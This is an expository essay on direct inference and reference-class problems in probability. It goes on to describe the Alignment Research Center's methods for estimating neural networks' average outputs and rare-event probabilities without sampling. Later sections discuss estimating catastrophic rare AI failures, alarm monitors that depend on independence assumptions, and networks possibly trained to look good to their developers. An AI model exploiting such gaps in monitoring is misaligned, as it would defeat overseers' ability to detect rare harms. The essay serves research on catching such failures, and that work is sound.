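Pollock could also point out that we can often recognize an exception. Once we know that m is even, we can infer that all its multiples are even, and we drop the estimate of one half. But although a defeasible rule may sometimes fail, we still need some reason to think that it usually succeeds for the kinds of properties we can describe.

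### Why we ask about a property

People rarely choose the properties they ask about at random. Insurers ask about age and mileage because they expect them to be connected with accidents. Suppose again that 10,000 of the drivers are couriers, with an accident rate of 12%. Among all 10,000-member subsets of the drivers, the accident rate has a standard deviation of about 0.24 percentage points, so the couriers' rate is about 21 standard deviations from the average. If the classes we describe were like randomly chosen subsets, we would almost certainly never come across one like this. But differences between groups of drivers are common enough for insurers to base their prices on them.

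The Martha example is convincing partly because we already believe that girlfriends' names have little to do with accidents. Suppose instead that an insurer's files mark some drivers as "type Q", and we don't know what this means. Most of us would be less confident that 7% of these drivers have an accident, because the insurer presumably had some reason for marking them.

If we let u and v vary separately, the average rate for type Q drivers is about 12%, and an insurer that wants to cover its costs needs this average. We might still choose 7% as a middle value, since we do not know whether type Q drivers are safer or more dangerous than the rest, and half of the weight falls on rates above 7% and half on rates below it. The average is higher than 7% because the rate can rise much further above 7% than it can fall below it.

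Pollock can treat our reasons for asking about a property as a possible defeater. Among all subproperties of B, the probability of agreement with B is 1. But C also belongs to the narrower class of subproperties that people ask about. Suppose that only two thirds of those agree with B. This would defeat the original reason for the estimate and leave a weaker one, with a probability of two thirds instead of 1. We could find the true figure only by checking how often such estimates turn out to be right, not by counting subsets, so although the estimate may well survive, its support would then come from experience.

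### The projectibility condition

The statistical syllogism applies only to properties that are projectible, or suitable for generalization. Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why induction needs such a condition. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, whereas grue ones would be blue. "Green" is therefore projectible and "grue" is not, although our observations fit both equally well.

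Without the condition, the statistical syllogism would lead to contradictions. Since 93% of the drivers do not have an accident, we have a reason to believe that Ryan will not have one. But Ryan also belongs to the class made up of him and all the drivers who do have an accident. Nearly everyone in this class has an accident, so we also have a reason to believe that he will have one. This second reason would even take priority, because its class is narrower than the class of all drivers. Thorn credits Kyburg with noticing this problem in 1961 and points out that later theories have mostly dealt with it by appealing to projectibility without explaining what projectibility is.

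Leeds's *A note on Pollock's system of direct inference* (1994) responded to the 1990 version of Pollock's theory, which required the properties in a direct inference to be projectible. In the later derivation, the condition applies to the statistical syllogism, which Pollock uses to infer from what is true of nearly all subproperties what is true of a particular one. Pollock says that "no one has a good analysis of projectibility" and assumes without argument that his probabilities about probabilities meet the condition.

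Much depends on this assumption. Call a driver "reversed" if he either has an accident or has a girlfriend named Martha, but not both. Since only 200 drivers have such a girlfriend, there must be between 6,800 and 7,200 reversed drivers, or about 7% of the total. Nearly all large subsets of the drivers have about the same proportion of reversed drivers as the whole class, just as they have about the same accident rate.

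If the boyfriends of Marthas are typical in their proportion of reversed drivers, about 7% of them are reversed. But a boyfriend of a Martha is reversed exactly when he does not have an accident, so about 93% of them would have one. They cannot be typical in both their accident rate and their proportion of reversed drivers, and counting subsets gives us no reason to prefer one to the other. We prefer the accident rate because having an accident is an ordinary property, while "reversed" is a contrived one that we defined using the boyfriends of Marthas. This is sensible, but it is a judgment about which properties are natural, and the 7% estimate of their accident rate depends on that judgment as much as on the count.

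Some Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them on evidence, also object that the statistical syllogism depends on how probable the conclusion is, but not on whether the evidence made it more probable. Suppose that 100 people out of 100,000 have a disease, and that a test detects all of them but also gives 999 false alarms. About 91% of the people who test positive are healthy, so according to the syllogism, a positive result is a strong reason to believe that someone is healthy. This sounds wrong because a positive result lowers the probability of being healthy from 99.9% to about 91%.

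The objection matters less for direct inference, because learning that the boyfriends of Marthas are Maryland drivers normally makes it more likely that their accident rate is close to 7%. The objection is still a reason to doubt that a high probability is always enough for the syllogism.

### Counting possible worlds

Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, count whole possible worlds instead of subsets. Their random-worlds method turns everything a person knows into degrees of belief.

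1. Choose a vocabulary, such as "jaundice", "hepatitis" and "Eric", and a number of individuals, N. A world is a complete way of applying the vocabulary to those individuals, so it determines who has jaundice, who has hepatitis and which individual is Eric.
2. Give every world the same weight.
3. Keep only the worlds in which everything the person knows is true. The degree of belief in a statement is the share of these worlds in which the statement is true.
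4. Since N is usually large but unknown, take the value that this share approaches as N grows.

Suppose a doctor knows that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and that Eric has jaundice. The method gives a degree of belief of 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis. To see why, suppose five people have jaundice and four of them have hepatitis. There are five ways to choose the one without hepatitis, and any of the five people could be Eric, which makes 25 worlds. In 20 of them, Eric has hepatitis. This is classical direct inference, and it follows from symmetry alone, without requiring nearly all subclasses to agree with the class.

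If exactly 80% of jaundice patients have hepatitis, the number of jaundice patients must be a multiple of five. Bacchus and colleagues avoid this implication by using "approximately 80%". This also lets them include rules of thumb, by interpreting "birds typically fly" as "approximately 100% of birds fly".

The method needs no separate list of defeaters. If we learn that Eric belongs to a narrower group of jaundice patients with a hepatitis rate of 30%, we discard the worlds in which this is false and count those that remain. By the same symmetry, our degree of belief that he has hepatitis becomes 0.3. Bacchus and colleagues derive both this preference for specific information and the practice of ignoring irrelevant information from general theorems about the method.

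For the boyfriends of Marthas, the two theories use the same count. If we keep the drivers and their accidents fixed, each subset of the drivers is a possible set of boyfriends. By the finite principle of agreement, nearly all of these sets have an accident rate close to 7%. More generally, when our knowledge consists of proportions among simple classes, the most common worlds are those with the greatest entropy, as Bacchus and colleagues explain. Pollock's method finds the same arrangements in these cases.

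Pollock says that random worlds yields his function Y, which combines two conditions, only when the base rate is one half, and even then only under very restrictive assumptions. This seems to underestimate the method. If we know the base rate and the rates for both tests in Bernard's case, then in nearly all worlds consistent with that knowledge, positive results on the two tests are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. Random worlds then gives 82% for people who test positive on both, as Pollock's function does.

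The theories differ more over what probabilities are. For Pollock, the known 7% is a proportion of physically possible cases. Bacchus and colleagues start with proportions among the individuals in a finite world, and in their theory, degrees of belief depend on what a person knows.

They also say openly that they give worlds equal weight because the person has no reason to prefer one to another. They say this principle of indifference fell into disrepute largely because of paradoxes in infinite or continuous cases, and they defend it for finite collections of worlds. Pollock maintains that his inferences follow from theorems and do not depend on "ad hoc postulates". But he also needs a reason to treat C as a typical subset, so his theory assumes equal weighting too, though less openly.

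Equal weights also make it impossible to learn from a sample. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, explains that if every complete description of the world has the same probability, observing some individuals does not change what we expect of others. Even if the first 99 swans we see are white, the hundredth is white in only half of the remaining worlds. The survey of 50 boyfriends raises the same difficulty.

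Carnap knew about this problem and chose weights that allow learning, but his theory permits a wide range of them. In Williamson's example, a sample suggests that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year. Carnap's theory then permits any degree of belief from 0.17 to 0.5 that a particular 21-year-old will get one. Bacchus and colleagues consider learning important but concentrate on what we can infer once we have the statistics.

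Counting has an advantage over a simple rule to use the narrowest class with known statistics. Williamson shows that this rule can conflict with the axioms of probability. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough, but 97% of those with tuberculosis do. If we know only that Cheesewright is 21, the rule gives a probability of 0.17 that he will develop a cough. If we also learn that he has tuberculosis, it gives 0.97. If we instead learn that he does not, it still gives 0.17, since we have no separate figure for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis. These three values are inconsistent unless the probability that he has tuberculosis is zero, because the first must be a weighted average of the other two.

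Pollock's count and random worlds both avoid the conflict by rejecting the last value. If 21-year-olds with tuberculosis cough more often than the average 21-year-old, those without it must cough less often. For example, if one 21-year-old in 20 has tuberculosis, the rate among the rest is about 12.8%.

### Williams's argument for induction

Donald Williams, an American philosopher, used the same counting fact in *The Ground of Induction* (1947) to argue from a sample to the class it comes from. He was responding to David Hume's problem of how to justify induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, a deductive justification seems impossible because even good inductions can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and an inductive justification would be circular.

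Williams began with a theorem. Suppose an insurer examines 2,500 drivers from a very large population and finds that 7% of them had an accident. Whatever the accident rate in the population is, about 95% or more of all 2,500-member samples have a rate within two percentage points of it. By the statistical syllogism, this sample is probably one of them, so the population's rate is probably between 5% and 9%. The theorem does not depend on the future being like the past, so the argument does not seem circular.

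Pollock argues from a known class to an unknown subclass, and Williams from a known subclass to an unknown class, but both have to treat one particular subset as typical. Critics object that the share of samples that match the population is the probability that ours matches only if we were equally likely to draw any of the samples. That condition can never hold for the future, because every sample we have comes from the past. Before 1697, for example, Europeans could observe many thousands of swans, all white, but none of their samples included the black swans of Australia.

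Defenders of Williams, including David Stove in the 1980s, replied that we do not need to assume random sampling. They held that we may treat our sample like any other unless we have a reason to think it is biased, which would be a defeater. This makes the argument consistent, but it does not make 95% the right measure of confidence. If an insurer draws names by lottery, the chance of a matching sample is about 95%. But if we do not know how the insurer chose the names, we have no such chance to rely on, even though we know of no bias.

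What we already know about the population can matter too. If earlier records show that accident rates in similar populations are always between 15% and 25%, a sample with a rate of 7% probably doesn't match its population, even if it was drawn by lottery. The proportion of all samples that match their population is the same whatever this sample contains. Williams's argument also needs the projectibility condition, because a sample of emeralds that are all green so far is equally a sample of emeralds that are all grue.

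Direct inference is better supported when we know how a class came to have its members. Suppose an insurer numbers its policies in the order people apply, and roughly 10,000 drivers have policy numbers ending in 7. The last digit selects drivers almost at random, so there is about a 95% chance that their accident rate is within half a percentage point of 7%. We cannot say this about the type Q drivers, because the insurer may have marked them for their accident records. The boyfriends of Marthas are probably more like the drivers whose numbers end in 7, but names vary with region and religion, and either of these could be connected with how people drive.

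## Estimating a neural network's average output without running it

The default estimate for a narrower class is easiest to defend when the class is picked almost at random, as when policyholders are grouped by the last digit of their policy number. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization, studies an estimation problem that meets this condition by design. Its researchers fill a neural network with random numbers and try to work out the network's average output from those numbers alone. They aim for a smaller error than they would get by using the same amount of computation to run the network on random inputs.

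The simplest neural networks, called multilayer perceptrons, turn one list of numbers into another in several steps, or layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers on the current list. The hidden layers, which are all but the last, then apply a fixed function, the activation function, to each sum. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The multipliers in the sums are the weights, each position on the list is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is the width, n. A network of width 256 with four hidden layers therefore has five grids of 256 × 256 weights, or 327,680 in all.

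Programmers usually set a network's weights at random, which is called random initialization, and training then adjusts them until the network does its task well. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. ReLU halves the average square of the sums, and the 2 makes up for this, so the numbers stay about the same size from layer to layer. The inputs are lists of n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. Once we fix the weights, each output has a definite average over all such inputs, which is the quantity to estimate.

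The usual method is to sample, running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. The mean squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. Sampling is much less useful for rare events, because a million runs will probably miss something that happens on one input in a billion. ARC cares about such cases because it wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic.

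### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

ARC's alternative starts from default independence, which for proportions is equivalent to nonclassical direct inference. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) also applies default independence to averages. Unless we know of a connection between two quantities, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages.

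For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so our first estimate of the probability that x and x+2 are both prime is 1/(ln N)². But if x is a prime above 2, then x+2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. After corrections in the other direction, the estimate ends up about 30% higher than the first one. The same default fails completely for x and x+1, because one of the two is always even.

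A very small network shows how this works for layers. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and we choose its weights for easy arithmetic instead of at random. The two neurons in the first hidden layer form the sums

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = x₁,

and ReLU turns these into a₁ and a₂. One neuron in the second hidden layer forms a₁ − a₂ and applies ReLU again. We want the average of the result, which an exact calculation puts at 0.178.

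Mean propagation carries forward the mean of each neuron and a single variance, averaged over the layer. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, a standard normal quantity has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The difference a₁ − a₂ therefore has mean 0, and if we presume that a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated, its variance is 2 × 0.341, or 0.682. If we also presume that the difference is normally distributed, its mean after ReLU is 0.399 times its standard deviation, or 0.329, nearly twice the true value.

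The error arises partly because a₁ and a₂ both depend on x₁, so they tend to rise and fall together and their difference varies less than we assumed. Covariance propagation corrects this by tracking the covariance of every pair of neurons as well as the means. The covariance of z₁ and z₂ is 0.6. ReLU passes on changes in a sum only when the sum is positive, which is half the time for each neuron, so we multiply 0.6 by ½ × ½ and get 0.15 for the covariance of a₁ and a₂. The variance of the difference falls to 0.682 − 2 × 0.15, or 0.382, and the estimate falls to 0.246.

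The factor of ½ × ½ is only the leading term of a longer formula. The exact covariance of a₁ and a₂ is 0.180, which would lower the estimate to 0.227. *Exact closed-form Gaussian moments of residual layers* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives exact formulas for such covariances for several activation functions. According to the analysis of Wu and colleagues, this refinement makes little difference in wide random networks, because the covariance of two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n and the omitted terms contain its square and higher powers.

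The shortcut does not work for a neuron's own variance, which stays about the same size however wide the network is. In the example it would give ½ × ½ × 1, or 0.25, instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one from their algorithm, its error no longer shrank as the width grew.

Even with exact covariances, the estimate for the small network is too high, because a₁ − a₂ is not normally distributed. It is 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens for about 35% of inputs. Cumulant propagation corrects for such departures from the normal distribution. A cumulant is the part of the average of a product that smaller groups of the same quantities do not account for. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of two quantities is their covariance.

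Third-order cumulants can capture dependence among three variables even when every pair is independent. Suppose that X and Y are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, but XYZ is always 1, so their third-order cumulant is 1. Covariance propagation would miss this dependence. In general, an algorithm that tracks cumulants up to order K treats all higher ones as zero, as they are for a normal distribution.

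In the small network, the third-order cumulant of a₁ − a₂ is zero by symmetry, and the fourth-order cumulant reflects the many cases where a₁ − a₂ is 0. Correcting for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.206.

| Carried forward to the second layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Means and average variance | 0.329 |
| Means and approximate covariance | 0.246 |
| Means and exact covariance | 0.227 |
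| The same, with the fourth-order cumulant | 0.206 |
| True value | 0.178 |

Large errors are expected when a layer has only two neurons. In a wide random network, each sum has many weakly related terms, so its distribution is much closer to normal. Errors begin at the second hidden layer. The first causes none at any width, because weighted sums of normal inputs are exactly normal, whether the weights are random or trained. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output of trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

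### The 2026 theorem and experiments

Wu and colleagues prove the following for networks with a fixed number of layers, random weights of the kind described above and polynomial activation functions:

*For any error target ε, where ε² is at most of order 1/n² and at least some fixed power of 1/n, an algorithm estimates each output with a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε².*

Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach the same error, so the algorithm is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof does not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended.

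The algorithm's advantage over sampling is that its error falls faster as the width n grows. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ. Covariance propagation, for example, multiplies n × n matrices, which takes about as much computation as running the network n times, apart from constants. Its mean squared error is of order 1/n², compared with 1/n for sampling with n runs. Higher orders require more computation, since there are n³ third-order cumulants and n⁴ fourth-order ones, but Wu and colleagues found a compressed way to store the highest-order ones that saves a factor of n.

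For a fixed set of weights, the algorithm estimates the network's average output over inputs, and its squared error is a single number. The theorem bounds the average of this squared error over random draws of the weights. It does not bound the error for any particular network, so the algorithm could fail badly on weights chosen to mislead it without contradicting the theorem. For sampling, the error is averaged over random draws of the inputs, and the guarantee holds for each network separately.

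Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using five random draws of the weights. They took the average over about 17 billion sampled inputs as the true value. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the algorithm had about a thousandth of sampling's mean squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. With eight, tracking fourth-order cumulants gave worse results than sampling.

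The error grows with depth because each layer's approximations feed into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error divided by the output's variance is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If the error follows this formula, doubling the depth multiplies the error by 16 when K is 4, whereas sampling's relative error does not depend on depth. The algorithm also performs poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

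To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a sum exceeds 3. They gave their algorithm about as much computing as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than guessing 0 when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm was typically off by less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower.

These gains are measured in arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, because nobody has optimized the code. Plain sampling is also a weak baseline. In the discussion of *ARC progress update matching sampling*, a reader pointed out that some sampling methods are much better, such as importance sampling, which draws more inputs from the regions that matter most. ARC replied that a good enough estimate from the weights should beat these too. The only evidence so far is one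 comparison with a method that spaces its inputs evenly. That method improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about ten, much less than ARC's algorithm did.

### The attempt to formalize unpredictable errors

Before ARC adopted sampling as its standard, it tried to define a good estimator by whether its estimates were consistent with one another. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

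Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the 20 numbers from 101 to 120. Before calculating any of them, we should expect 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all 20 calculations the sum is 78. Before we start, we should have no reason to expect the estimate to rise or fall, because if we had one, we should already have changed the estimate.

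In one version of this requirement, an estimator's best guess about the estimate it would make after considering more arguments must equal its present estimate. But an estimator could meet it with a special rule to repeat its present estimate whenever it is asked about a future one. The requirement also concerns the estimator's guesses about its own program, so it helps little in deciding what the estimates for simple quantities should be.

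Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried a version that averages over a specified collection of problems. Let Y be the true value for a problem, f the estimate and X some other quantity that we can calculate easily. The estimator is accurate with respect to X if

the average of (Y − f) × X over the collection is 0.

This means adding a multiple of X to the estimate could not reduce the mean squared error. They tested the idea on two problems.

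The first problem was to estimate the average product of many correlated normal quantities by combining simpler estimates. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that finding the accurate linear combination is as hard as a class of counting problems that researchers do not expect any efficient algorithm to solve.

The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a grid of numbers, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. If a two-by-two grid has rows (a, b) and (c, d), its permanent is ad + bc. Three simple estimates of it are half the product of the row sums, half the product of the column sums, and an eighth of the square of the total. If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, the most accurate linear combination of these estimates is 0.8 times the sum of the first two minus 0.4 times the third. A grid of positive numbers always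 has a positive permanent, but for a grid with one entry of 100 and three entries of 1, this combination gives about −369 instead of the correct 101.

Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the third estimate always gives a positive result for positive grids, but this estimator is not accurate in the required sense. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues concluded that averaging over a collection of problems was unlikely to lead to a good definition. They kept the idea that errors should be unpredictable but left open how to formalize it.

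### The matching sampling principle

Comparing estimators with sampling gave ARC a standard it could test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this standard as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. A first version of the conjecture is that every network has an explanation of its structure, at most a fixed multiple of the network's size, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling in the same time.

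This version is too easy to satisfy, because the "explanation" could simply be the answer. ARC's remedy is to split the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and to ask for the average over x in a randomly chosen context. A short explanation cannot list the answers for all contexts, since 100 binary digits already allow about 10³⁰ of them. The final version is as follows:

*For every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator, and for every network of that type there is a short explanation, such that for any N, the estimator takes at most about as long as N runs of the network, and its mean squared error over random contexts is at most 1/N times the average variance of the output within a context.*

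The last quantity is the mean squared error of sampling with N runs. The random-network problem is a special case in which the weights are the context. Because the weights have no structure beyond their randomness, the estimator needs no explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the estimator must not assume that untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried. Suppose a network gives 0 or 1 for each of 2ⁿ inputs, and the explanation suggests an average of 0 but contains no other information. If the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it should answer 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1. If the network does always give 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator may answer 1 only after receiving it.

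The conjecture rests on the idea that a large departure from the default estimate must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 binary digits and the default estimate of its average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. With 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated outputs, a gap that large would practically never occur by chance. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit use the same digits, which makes those parts correlated, and an explanation can describe this. Another is that only the first ten digits affect the output. There are then just 1,024 different cases, and a gap of 0.01 could easily occur by chance. The explanation only has to identify the digits that matter, and the estimator can check the cases itself.

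ARC's clearest example of what structure can save concerns a program that checks a system's output for signs of catastrophe. Suppose it raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, that each holds with probability one in a million, and that we know from the structure of the system that they are independent. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. We would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this by sampling, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately. (Three million runs would give only a rough figure, with about one success for each condition. About 300 million would reduce the error of the product to around 17%.)

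Nearly all of this saving depends on independence. Suppose a rare kind of input, with probability one in a billion, makes all three conditions hold at once. Each condition's probability rises by only about 0.1%, which is far too little to notice in a few million runs, but an alarm becomes about a billion times more likely. An explanation that reliably established independence would therefore be valuable, but presuming independence for lack of evidence against it would be dangerous here.

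### Trained networks and the search for explanations

By late 2026, ARC's results for random networks had not been extended to trained ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator's explanation after each small change that training makes to the weights. Cumulant propagation does not do this, because it ignores high-order cumulants, and training can make particular ones important. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

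ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The output passes through another activation function, so exact formulas for the hidden layer are not enough. In 2025, ARC could supply the structural information that the estimator would need, but did not yet have an efficient way to calculate the answer from it in general. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a mid-2026 overview by an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial problem in which an explanation improves the estimate. It adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

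The problem is not fully solved even for random networks. In June 2026, ARC announced a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates of their average output, starting with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers. ARC acknowledged in the announcement that its methods break down as depth grows and that even tiny trained networks are difficult.

A deeper objection is that a good explanation might exist but be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code for any reasonable time would teach us nothing we couldn't learn by running it. If a network's weights were this hard to decipher, we couldn't find the explanation by studying the finished network.

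ARC's reply is to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Its "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle requires that finding the explanation take at most a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC would accept doubling the total computing time. This version averages the error over both contexts and the randomness of training.

This reply deals with deliberate scrambling, because anyone who watches the scrambling has seen the original program. But ordinary training starts from random weights rather than a readable program and makes many small changes to them, so an observer would have to recognize structure that nobody wrote down. Watching training gives the observer more information than the finished weights do, but ARC has not shown that this is enough, or that the computation required would stay close to that of training.

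Real data raise a separate difficulty, because analyzing a network's weights can't reveal facts about its inputs, such as how often people ask for help with homework. ARC proposes to learn such facts by sampling and to use mechanistic analysis only for the network. It reasons that training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose. According to the 2026 overview, ARC has done little concrete work on this approach.

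In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. His main reason for hope is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so an automatic search that finds patterns in networks might be able to explain them too. However, some of those explanations took mathematicians far longer to find than the patterns did, and the principle allows only a fixed multiple of the training time. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within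 six to twelve months.

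## How nearly-all results differ from on-average results

The principle of agreement is about nearly all large subsets, while the 2026 theorem about random networks bounds an average, the mean squared error over random draws of the weights. An average can be exactly right even when no single case is close to it. It can also be far from a value that nearly all the cases are close to.

### The average over subsets of one size

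If we take all the subsets of B with k members and average their proportions of A, the result is exactly p. This needs no margin, no allowance for exceptions and no minimum size. Suppose again that Ed and Frank have an accident and Greg and Hal do not.

| Members | Accident rates of the subsets | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 |
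| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If half the members of B are in A, the proportion of A in each one-member subset is either 0 or 1, yet these proportions average one half. This is because each member of B belongs to the same number of k-member subsets. Pooling all these subsets therefore counts each member of B equally often, so the pool has the same proportion of A as B. Since the subsets are equally large, the pool's proportion is also the average of theirs.

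In *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, Thorn builds a version of direct inference on this identity. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers (NCOs), and we know nothing about how many of them are in its ten-member command unit. About 4.8% of all ten-member subsets of the company contain no NCO, 18.1% contain one, and so on. Thorn treats these shares as the probabilities that the command unit contains each number of NCOs, which makes the expected proportion of NCOs in the unit 25%.

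This reverses Pollock's order. Thorn applies the classical rule to the command unit, as one member of the class of ten-member subsets, and obtains a class-to-class rule. He treats a single soldier as a one-member subset, so he doesn't need infinitely many possible cases.

But the conclusion is weaker than Pollock's. No ten-member unit can contain 2.5 NCOs, and only about 56% of such units contain two or three. The two conclusions can differ more if we know more. Suppose we learn that either 20% or 30% of the unit are NCOs. Of the ten-member subsets that fit, 52.6% have two NCOs and the rest have three, so the expected proportion is 24.7%. (Thorn gives 51.5% and 24.85%, which seems to be a slip.) The true proportion cannot be 24.7%, but 24.7% is still a sensible probability that Bill, a member of the unit, is an NCO.

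Averaging also does not remove the need for projectibility. The average proportion of "reversed" drivers over all 200-member subsets equals their proportion among all drivers, just as the average accident rate over those subsets equals the overall rate. These equalities hold only if subsets of the same size have the same weight, which is why the average for type Q drivers was 12% under a different weighting.

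### Errors that cancel

An estimate can be right on average merely because its errors cancel. In the networks that Wu and colleagues study, the last step computes sums whose random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so each output averages 0 over all draws of the weights. An estimate of 0 for every network is therefore right on average, even though it ignores the weights.

Physicists call an average over the weights "annealed" and an average for one fixed set of weights "quenched". Wu and colleagues estimate the quenched average, which typically differs from 0 by about 0.8 in a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Always answering 0 therefore gives a mean squared error of about 0.64, roughly the same as running the network twice.

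Christiano and colleagues use a simpler example in their 2024 paper on unpredictable errors. The goal is to estimate 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimates 0 and 3c₂ both have an average error of zero, but their mean squared errors are 13 and 4. The better estimate still misses by 2c₁, so anyone who can see c₁ can predict the error and remove it by adding 2c₁.

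The same thing happens in direct inference when we learn about a class in between. If we estimate an accident rate of 7% for every 200-member subset of the drivers, our average error is zero. But among subsets containing only couriers, whose overall rate is 12%, the estimate is too low by five percentage points on average. Subproperty defeat corrects this predictable error. An estimate is therefore right on average only over a particular collection, and we have to choose that collection, just as we had to choose a class for Flint.

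### From an average to nearly all cases, and back

Squared errors cannot cancel, so a small mean squared error does tell us about most cases. Suppose it is 0.0001. An error of more than 0.05 has a square of more than 0.0025. If more than 4% of cases had errors that large, they alone would raise the mean above 0.04 × 0.0025, which is 0.0001. So at most 4% of cases are off by more than 0.05. In general:

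*The share of cases with an error of more than δ is at most the mean squared error divided by δ².*

This rule implies that at most 1% of the cases are off by more than 0.1. For a margin of 0.01, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out.

The figure of 0.0001 is realistic for the network estimates. If a network's output has variance 1, averaging 10,000 runs estimates the mean output with a mean squared error of 0.0001. An algorithm that matches this accuracy on average over random weights is therefore off by more than 0.05 for at most 4% of networks.

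The rule also gives a short proof of agreement for subsets of a fixed size. The average proportion of A in k-member subsets is p, and the mean squared distance from p is at most p(1−p)/k. So the share of subsets whose proportion differs from p by more than δ is at most p(1−p)/(kδ²), which shrinks as k grows. For one-member subsets with p = 0.5, the mean squared distance is 0.25, so the rule doesn't exclude the possibility that every subset's proportion differs from p by nearly 0.5.

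This proof is simple, but its bounds are loose. It requires about 65,000 members to guarantee that 99% of subsets have an accident rate within one percentage point of 7%, whereas the calculation with the bell-shaped curve required only about 4,300. For the 200 boyfriends of Marthas, it allows up to 13% of subsets to be off by more than five points, although only about 0.4% are.

To get from a result about nearly all cases to one about the average, we need a limit on how large the errors in the exceptions can be. If all but a share ε of cases have errors of at most δ, and no error is larger than M, then the average error is at most δ + εM. Proportions lie between 0 and 1, so M is at most 1. If 99% of subsets have proportions within 0.01 of p, the average distance from p is at most about 0.02.

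Costs have no such limit. Suppose an AI system does no harm on nearly all inputs but causes a trillion dollars of damage on one in a billion. The average damage is $1,000 per input. If we tested a million inputs, we would have a 99.9% chance of seeing no damage and estimating the average as zero. ARC warns that ordinary training may never include this kind of rare but very costly failure, and so may produce a model that does nothing to avoid it.

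### Rare failures

The typical case and the average case can differ even when the exceptions are limited in size. Suppose that one network in a million fails on every input and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is one in a million, but the typical rate is zero. If instead every network fails on one input in a million, the average and typical rates are both one in a million.

If we pick one network at random and run it a billion times, the expected number of failures is 1,000 in both situations. In the first, we will almost certainly see none, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that all billion runs fail. In the second, we will see about 1,000. A single run shows which kind of network we have in the first situation, while a million runs in the second have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

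A person who uses one network may care mostly about the typical rate. A regulator responsible for a million separately trained networks should expect one of them to fail all the time, so a result about nearly all networks is not enough for the regulator.

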